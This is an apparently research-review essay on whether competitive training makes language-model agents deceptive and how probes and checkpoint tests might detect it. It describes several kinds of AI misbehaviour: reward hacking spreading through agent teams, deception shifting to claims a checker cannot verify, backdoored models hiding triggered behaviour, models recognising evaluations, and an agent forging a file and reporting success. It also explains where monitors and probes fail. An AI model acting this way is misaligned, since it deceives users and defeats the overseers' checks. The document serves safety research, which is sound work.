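The best evidence that relative reward makes deception more likely comes from Floreano and colleagues' experiments with unrelated robots, whose lights were misleading under individual selection but useful under group selection. The comparison also changed whose success counted, so it does not isolate the effect of relative reward. For AI systems more generally, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls the question of whether relative reward makes agents more prone to conflict "largely unanswered".

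Commenters on *Eight claims about multi agent AGI safety* considered whether training many agents together might create group selection for honesty. The robot experiments show that it can, at least within a group. But rewarding a whole team gives its members no reason to be honest with outsiders. In the game Werewolf, the werewolves share a reward for fooling the villagers. Onyame and colleagues found that cooperating agents deceived their manager more often than single agents did.

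When claims can be checked, the evidence suggests that deception changes form more than it decreases. In He and colleagues' experiment, the hidden players moved from known falsehoods towards accusations that others could not easily check. The customer-service agents whose customers could look up the rules did not clearly lie more after training, but other features of that experiment may explain this. Whether anyone actually checks also matters, because a false claim that buyers never check is as safe for the seller as one they cannot check.

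**Memory and reputation.** A good memory helps agents both to catch liars and to choose whom to deceive. Lin and Hou's poker agents, for example, tailored bluffs to particular opponents only when they could keep notes. Reputation can also create a reason to deceive, as in McNally and Jackson's model. A damaged reputation may not deter an agent that fails to connect the damage with its lies, as Yang and colleagues' sellers apparently failed to do.

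A shared record of teammates' work can spread cheating among agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

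Rejecting the cheat offered little protection, as 34% of agents cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Agents can therefore learn how to cheat from a public record that is supposed to deter cheating by exposing it. None of these agents had a rival, and the experiments changed what they read, not their weights.

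Training against a single opponent rewards whatever fools that opponent. In experiments by He and colleagues, hidden players became much better at beating the model they had trained against but no better at beating an unfamiliar one. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent trained with too narrow a range of negotiating partners can become badly overconfident, and recommend tests with varied partners. Training against varied opponents should favour more general prediction, but it could also produce deception that works on more targets. Opponents that learn may limit deception, because a trick loses value once they stop responding to it, as happened with the light signals in Mitri and colleagues' robots.

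A third party who judges the competitors makes deception easier if it sees only what they choose to present. Wei and colleagues found a large increase in invented claims, while El and Zou found mostly small increases. This difference suggests that the judge can matter more than the rival, although the studies differ too much to compare the numbers directly. An automatic grader is also a judge, so the growing sensitivity to graders in Højmark and colleagues' experiment is relevant too.

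Rewarding agents for winning can reinforce both correct inferences about other agents and successful lies, while rewarding accurate inference reinforces only the inferences. Zhang and colleagues' models became much better at working out hidden roles when rewarded for accuracy, and most of the extra gain in Sarkar and colleagues' version of Among Us came from training crewmates to identify the impostor. By contrast, rewarding crewmates for changing others' beliefs may have encouraged them to invent evidence. These experiments show that inference can be improved on its own, but not whether models that are better at it would lie more once rewarded for winning.

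### Does competition breed deceptive agents?

Hammond and colleagues argue that competition could give AI systems undesirable dispositions as well as skills. Training selects some behaviours over others, and developers and users then choose which models to keep. Human evolution plausibly favoured traits such as dishonesty and vengefulness because they helped in conflicts. Similar traits might help AI systems with opposing goals or whose success depends on outperforming others. As agents adapt, they also create new problems for one another to solve, which may produce unplanned capabilities.

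The table supports only part of this cautious argument. Opposed goals favour deception when information is hidden and an agent benefits from creating a false impression. But in McNally and Jackson's model, which Hammond and colleagues cite among their evidence on conflict-prone traits, deception arises because partners cooperate selectively. Neither the cheating in Vaid's teams nor o3's behaviour required rivals. "Competition" is therefore too broad a category for predicting which training runs will produce deception.

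The same selection process can also affect models differently depending on their starting dispositions. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of language models played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations began at around 70% and declined, while Gemini populations were often below 60%. However, the experiment measured cooperation, and a model can refuse to cooperate without deceiving anyone.

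#### The domestication argument

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply to a stronger version of the evolutionary argument, made by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks in 2023. Hendrycks argued that AI development already meets the conditions for natural selection, because systems vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from successful ones. He expected this process to favour selfish and deceptive AIs.

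Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have used selection to make many dogs gentle and obedient. The result depends on who chooses and what they want, and humans still choose which AI systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domestication ensures safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and may build AI weapons. They would expect selfishness to evolve if AIs began to copy themselves and compete without human control, which they call "going feral".

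They also argue that market competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. The table suggests that this comparison is weaker for deception. Customers can punish an unsafe airline because a plane crash is hard to hide, but a successful deception leaves them satisfied, and the market may reward it.

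Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that the AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection assumes what it should explain. If the selfishness instead built up gradually, designers would have to miss it or fail to select against it at every stage. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that selection will produce power-hungry AIs, but it does not rule out functional deception. When a werewolf player wins by accusing an innocent villager, the reward favours the accusation directly, even if the player has no desire for its own survival.

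Domestication also works only on traits that the breeder can see. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". They acknowledge that the inner workings of AI systems are largely opaque, but point out that breeders knew nothing about DNA either, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. However, people can notice that a potato is poisonous when it makes someone ill, whereas a deceptive answer may look better than an honest one. Training usually selects behavior automatically according to a reward, so designers apply their foresight mainly when they choose that reward.

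Gray Swan's figures give the domestication argument some support. All the developers compete in the same market, yet their models' cheating rates differ enormously, so commercial rivalry does not force every model to cheat often. Some developers may select against cheating more effectively, or some models may have learned to recognise what a test rewards. In the second case, a low score would reveal less about how a model behaves elsewhere.

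### What designers can change

The most direct way to train an agent to understand others without favouring false statements is to reward it for correctly predicting their roles, knowledge or preferences, but not for changing their beliefs. Rewarding every statement in a winning game, by contrast, can favour false ones. The agent could still use its predictive skill to deceive if it later had a reason to.

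When an agent has to persuade someone, the designer can reduce the reward for creating false impressions. The designer could show the judge the product description as well as the sales pitch, or delay the reward until the customer has used the product. Both changes would tie the reward more closely to the real result. Instructions to be honest are less dependable, since they restrained the sellers in Tang and colleagues' study but had little effect on those in Yang and colleagues' study.

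Hammond and colleagues also suggest designing the order of the training environments. An agent could first learn in situations that reward simple cooperation and then move to harder ones, with designers adjusting the amount of competition and hidden information. This has not been tested as a remedy for deception. The evidence in the last two sections of the table, on judges and on rewards for reading other players, suggests a simpler experiment. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same game, reward some for winning and others only for reading other players, and then compare how often they mislead a judge.

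#### Penalties that move deception elsewhere

Penalising false statements seems an obvious solution, but it works only on the statements that a checker can identify. Let s be the probability that a strategy succeeds, m the probability that the checker flags it, and P the penalty. If success is worth 1, the average reward is

s − mP

The following numbers are illustrative. They allow for the checker wrongly flagging 2% of honest answers.

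| Strategy | Success (s) | Flagged (m) | Reward without penalty | Reward with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Checkable falsehood | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Misleading but uncheckable claim | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Without a penalty, training favours false claims that the checker can detect. Adding a penalty shifts training towards misleading claims that the checker cannot distinguish from honest answers. A larger penalty would not help, because it would reduce the rewards for honest answers and these misleading claims by the same amount. The designer would have to improve the checker or make misleading claims less likely to succeed.

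The model that evaded a monitor in Smith et al.'s loan example shows such a shift in practice. The model in He et al. moved from outright falsehoods to partial lies even without a specific penalty for lying.

Safety training can also teach models to hide misbehaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples designed to provoke it taught the models to hide it better. Starace and colleagues propose that researchers who build high-risk deceptive systems be required to develop ways of detecting and reducing the deception at the same time.

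A penalty may also change only what a model believes about its grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes a model that learns that its grader wants good behaviour and behaves well to please it. It might behave differently when no grader seems to be present. Højmark and colleagues raise the same concern, because while a grader is watching, a model that is honest for reward can look identical to one that is honest for its own reasons.

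To find out whether a penalty has reduced deception or only shifted it to other forms, designers need to measure forms that the penalty does not cover. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a similar approach for cheating on computer tasks. It plants loopholes, automatically detects when an agent uses them, and varies how much the agent's instructions reveal about them. Designers of a hidden-role game could penalise false claims about past votes, then count how often players accuse someone they know to be innocent.

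## How deception could be detected early in training

Detecting deception early can mean noticing a change in a model before deception reliably earns reward, while designers can still alter that reward, or before the change appears outside the training task. It can rarely mean catching a model's first lie, because language models can already deceive before competitive training begins.

He and colleagues tested conversations outside the games at four checkpoints (saved copies of the model), with none between the end of imitation and update 180. By update 180, false accusations had increased in the games and partial lies had increased outside them, so the results do not show which increased first. More frequent tests would be needed to see whether one predicts the other.

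### Tracking behaviour across checkpoints

If every checkpoint plays the same deals, a change in behaviour cannot come from easier roles or different seating. Using the same deals also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose a model lies in 20 of 60 deals at one checkpoint and in 30 of the same 60 at the next. If these were treated as separate samples, the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p is about 0.06). But if the model started lying in 12 deals and stopped in 2, the evidence for a change is stronger. If its tendency to lie had not changed, each of those 14 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. He and colleagues used this method, McNemar's test, to compare win rates, and it would work equally well for lies.

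Different kinds of deception need to be counted separately, because a combined rate can hide a rise in one of them. In He and colleagues' main run, false accusations nearly doubled while known falsehoods and white lies fell, so the sum of the three rates rose only from 45% after imitation to 48% after 180 updates and 50% after 240. This sum is crude, because one speech can count more than once and the figure for falsehoods leaves out one game.

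Omissions are the hardest to count, because an observer must establish what the speaker knew and should have said. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for this in a benchmark of 477 office and household tasks, each paired with a version without pressure. An agent conceals something if its report implies completeness but leaves out an important fact the agent already knew. It equivocates if it uses evasive wording about a problem it has already seen. A tool's output counts as known only from the following turn, so predicting success before an error message arrives is classed as a mistake rather than a lie.

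In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One model reported the problem. Another wrote its own "return label" file, sent it under the original filename and reported success. The second model scored higher on task completion, so a reward based on that score would have favoured the deception.

Counting deceptive acts can miss rare deception and also produce false alarms. If a model never lies in 360 deals, its true rate of lying could still be as high as 0.8%, at the 95% confidence level. If designers run 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. They could reduce this risk by repeating a test with new deals before acting on its result.

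Testing models under pressure might reveal a change in deception sooner than observing their ordinary behaviour. *DecepEval* (2026) pairs neutral versions of 1,532 tasks with versions that add pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These inducements increased deception even in models that rarely deceived without them. Designers could run both versions at every checkpoint and watch for a widening gap in deception rates. But *DecepEval* evaluated finished models, so it does not show that this gap would widen before ordinary behaviour changed.

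### When a signal informs allies but not rivals

Another possible warning is that an agent's messages remain useful to allies but become less useful to rivals. Suppose an agent knows which of two rooms is dangerous and names one of them to another player. Each room is equally likely to be dangerous, and the agent names the right one with probability p in either case. Its message then contains

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

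bits of information. The following numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | Correct to allies | Information for allies | Correct to rivals | Information for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 92% | 0.60 bits | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 3 | 94% | 0.67 bits | 50% | 0.00 bits |
| 4 | 95% | 0.71 bits | 20% | 0.28 bits |

At checkpoint 2, a rival is still right three times out of four when it believes the agent, so the deception does not yet reliably benefit the agent. But with 100 trials for each kind of listener, the 17-percentage-point gap between them would already be more than three standard errors.

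At checkpoint 3, rivals learn nothing from the message. At checkpoint 4, the information rises again because the agent now lies consistently, and a rival that knew this could choose the opposite room and be right 80% of the time. This would look like a partial return to honesty if designers measured only information. Mitri and colleagues' information index for robot lights has the same limitation, since it would equal 1 if food were always in the dimmest quadrant. Designers therefore need to track whether messages are correct as well as how much information they contain.

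The gap could also have a cause other than deception, such as rivals asking harder questions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) avoided this problem by using matched prompts that differed only in whether the speaker was an "ally" or a "rival". In each prompt, the speaker asked for a secret bit, either 0 or 1, that the model knew. Two of the trained models gave rivals false answers about half the time, but only because they gave the same answer whatever the bit was. Counting false answers separately for each value of the bit reveals this.

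### Tests borrowed from animal research

An agent could treat allies and rivals differently simply by responding to the word "rival". *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) argues that strategic deception is harder to measure than false output because researchers must show that the behaviour serves a goal. One approach it lists is to compare behaviour under different incentives. Animal experiments suggest more specific comparisons.

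The peephole experiment with ravens varied whether a rival could see the ravens without letting the ravens see the rival. An equivalent test for a language model would change what a listener knows while keeping the other cues fixed. Suppose the agent speaks privately to Ann about how it voted. In one version of the prompt, only Ann saw the vote, and in the other, only Ben did. The two versions use the same words with the names swapped. An agent that tracks Ann's knowledge should lie about its vote mainly when Ann did not see it, whereas one that responds only to the words "saw the vote" would lie equally often in both versions.

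A pretrained model may have learned a rule about people who "saw" something, so a stricter test would not state what Ann knows. The agent could first use a game log and discover that it shows vote totals but not who cast each vote. Later, the agent would learn only that Ann had read that log. To work out that Ann did not know how it had voted, the agent would have to apply its own experience of the log to her, as the ravens may have done with the peephole.

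Researchers can also swap the opponent, as He and colleagues did with their hidden players. If a player then wins less often, the new opponent may be stronger, or a strategic deceiver may have misjudged it. Even before training, the hidden players won 45.8% of games against the training opponent and only 26.7% against the new one. It is therefore better to measure how much performance against each opponent changes during training.

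Researchers can learn more from how an agent changes its tactics than from whether it wins. They could introduce an opponent that checks claims and openly rejects false ones. An agent relying on habit would probably keep making false claims, while one that models its opponent should switch to another tactic. He et al. changed the opponent but did not vary what a given opponent had seen or believed.

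A third test changes the agent's preferences, as in the projection test on negotiation transcripts. Repeating this test at every checkpoint would show whether an agent that seemed to be getting better at reading rivals was really projecting its own preferences onto them. Researchers could then change what the listener wants. A strategic seller should exaggerate a product's speed to a buyer who wants speed and its battery life to one who wants battery life, even if the seller's own preferences stay the same.

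| What changes | Pattern expected from a habit | Pattern expected from a model of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the target or another player saw the fact | Lies equally often | Lies mainly when the target did not see it |
| Whether the opponent rejects false claims | Repeats the same claim | Changes tactic |
| The agent's own preferences | No clear prediction | Still predicts the target correctly |
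| The target's preferences | Makes the same false claim | Changes the false claim to suit the target |

The clearest sign of strategic deception would be an agent that adjusts its false statements when the target's knowledge and preferences change, including in ways the agent did not encounter in training. No single response would be enough, because a learned rule could produce any one of them. A combination of responses would be harder to explain with separate rules, as Bugnyar and colleagues argued for their ravens. A negative result would be less informative, since a model might track the target's beliefs but do it badly.

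### Fitting a probe

Probes could in principle detect deception in statements that nobody can check. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to fit the kind of probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025.

Researchers take about 200 factual statements and give each to a model twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They supply the words of the response, so the text is identical in both versions. For each token, they record the activity at one layer of the network as a list of numbers, h. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. They then fit the formula

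P(deceptive instruction | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Fitting chooses the weights w and the offset b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights. In practice h consists of thousands of numbers, but if it were only two, (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then w · h + b would be 1.5 and the probability would be about 0.82.

The probe learns which instruction the model received, which may not match whether the model lied. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in new situations, including ones where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After correcting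 it, they caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) reports that Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso used linear probes to detect deception in Among Us in 2025, along with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features. In a game like this, a probe could separate impostors from crewmates by detecting their roles rather than deception, even when an impostor was telling the truth. Researchers therefore need to label individual statements and include true ones by impostors. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that sparse features performed about as well as ordinary activity, so they are not clearly an improvement.

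Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of this type often flag harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. When they tested the original method on ten sets of examples with the model Gemma 2 9B, its average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which models contradicted facts they knew, it was 0.374, so the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

The choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. The best single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each of the ten sets after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, an optimistic figure. Probes fitted and tested on the same kind of example reached at least 0.993 on nine of the sets. Information that distinguishes deceptive from honest answers is therefore usually present, but a probe fitted on one kind of deception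 may not detect it in another.

Moustafa and colleagues found a larger gap in models that denied knowing how to do something dangerous. A standard probe scored 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one, while probes fitted on these denials scored 0.94 and 0.95.

### Why a truth probe can point the wrong way

A model that scores near zero may still be tracking the truth. In Jayabahu's game, for example, the reward favoured telling an ally the secret bit and a rival the opposite.

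| Speaker | Secret bit | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The secret bit and the rewarded answer are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies could therefore be detecting either one. If it detects the rewarded answer, it will rank the rival trials in exactly the wrong order for the secret bit. On rival trials, the probe's AUROC for the secret bit and its AUROC for the rewarded answer must add up to 1.

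Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals on every trial. Probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. Their labels gave the true bit in both contexts, so they could not succeed by tracking the rewarded answer. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 also changed from trial to trial, which kept the probes from relying on the letter the model was about to produce.

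The mixed probes had about twice as many examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret bit, and the probe may have detected a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe scored at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 deeper in the network. However, that model was following an instruction to deceive, because reward training had not produced reliable deception in this version.

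A game's designers know the roles and hidden facts, so they can label the truth in every conversation. But before a model begins to lie, its answers to rivals are true, so even mixed trials cannot separate the truth from what the model is about to say. Designers could instruct an early checkpoint to lie on some trials, though a probe fitted on instructed lies may not detect lies the model learns in training.

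If researchers fit a new probe at each checkpoint, its score may change because the probe has changed, not the model's representation of the truth. Jayabahu demonstrated this with 14 versions of a prompt for a model with unchanged weights. Newly fitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

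A fixed probe is not always better. On a different task, one fell to 0.282 while newly fitted probes reached 1.000, so researchers should report results from both kinds. In three training runs with Llama-3.1-8B, the final-layer score of the ally-fitted probe collapsed only when the model was lying to rivals almost every time. A sudden drop in such a score would therefore be a late warning, whereas the gap between answers to allies and rivals could appear much sooner.

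### How well detectors work in larger tests

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors transfer from instructed lies to trained ones by comparing four detectors on 31 models instructed to lie and 13 models trained to conceal something. One of the trained models used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning confirmed that it believed the user was female.

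Two of the four detectors were probes, the third used the probabilities of the model's answers, and the fourth was another model that read the written reasoning. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.50. The first three had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. The fourth scored 0.82 on trained lies, partly because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to check what the models believed.

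In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results after fitting probes on 152,980 transcripts, some of them from deception games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software. Their best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two tests of agents carrying out hidden tasks. On seven models trained by Cooney and colleagues and one new model, five of the eight AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997. The probes kept improving on hidden tasks as the number of training examples grew.

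These figures can't be compared directly with balanced accuracy, because AUROC does not depend on choosing a threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the trained lies that a monitor could identify from the model's written reasoning. Their results still suggest that earlier probes were weak partly because they lacked varied examples.

The new model had a hidden goal only when it talked to business customers. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to them but flagged only 2% of its denials to customers on a free service. The model may not have had the goal when it talked to the free-service customers, in which case those denials were not lies. Finding no sign of deception in one context is therefore weak evidence that the model is honest in another.

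Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements that a model believes are false, not misleading truths. This gap is serious for competitive training because deception could shift from known falsehoods to misleading truths, as it did in He and colleagues' model. Such probes could then detect less deception even though the model misled people just as often.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive cases when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept*, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught only 56.8% of deceptive cases at a false alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. Early in training, when deception may be uncommon, most alerts could be false. If 50 of 10,000 runs were deceptive, this probe at the 1% setting would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 100 honest runs. Designers could use such a probe to select runs for closer inspection,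 but could not treat an alert as proof of deception.

The probes in *AgentDecept* also read the activity of a separate model as it processed the agents' transcripts. Their scores measure how well that model's activity reflects deception in a text, which may differ from what happened inside the agent that wrote it.

### Turning internal activity into text

A probe tests for something that researchers have chosen in advance. Other methods turn a model's internal activity into words, which might reveal something researchers had not thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model for this purpose. The first describes a piece of internal activity, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair for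 accurate reconstruction.

In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Such descriptions could help interpret checkpoint tests, because a model that recognises a test deal may behave differently in other games. However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

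The Jacobian lens instead calculates how activity in the middle of a network relates to the words the network could produce. It averages this relationship over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method by grouping similar activity and largely discarding the groups that gave poor results. The new version more reliably identified intermediate concepts that models used in reasoning, but the researchers call the work preliminary.

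Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has made such methods a higher priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may become less effective. Methods that turn a model's internal activity into words already contribute to Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not consider these methods reliable enough to be a primary defence.

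Researchers can check such a description with the observer test. If the description indicates that the agent expects Ann to believe a lie because she did not see the vote, they can change the prompt so that Ann did see it. Both the description and the agent's statement should then change. If only the description changes, the agent may represent what Ann knows without using it to decide what to say.
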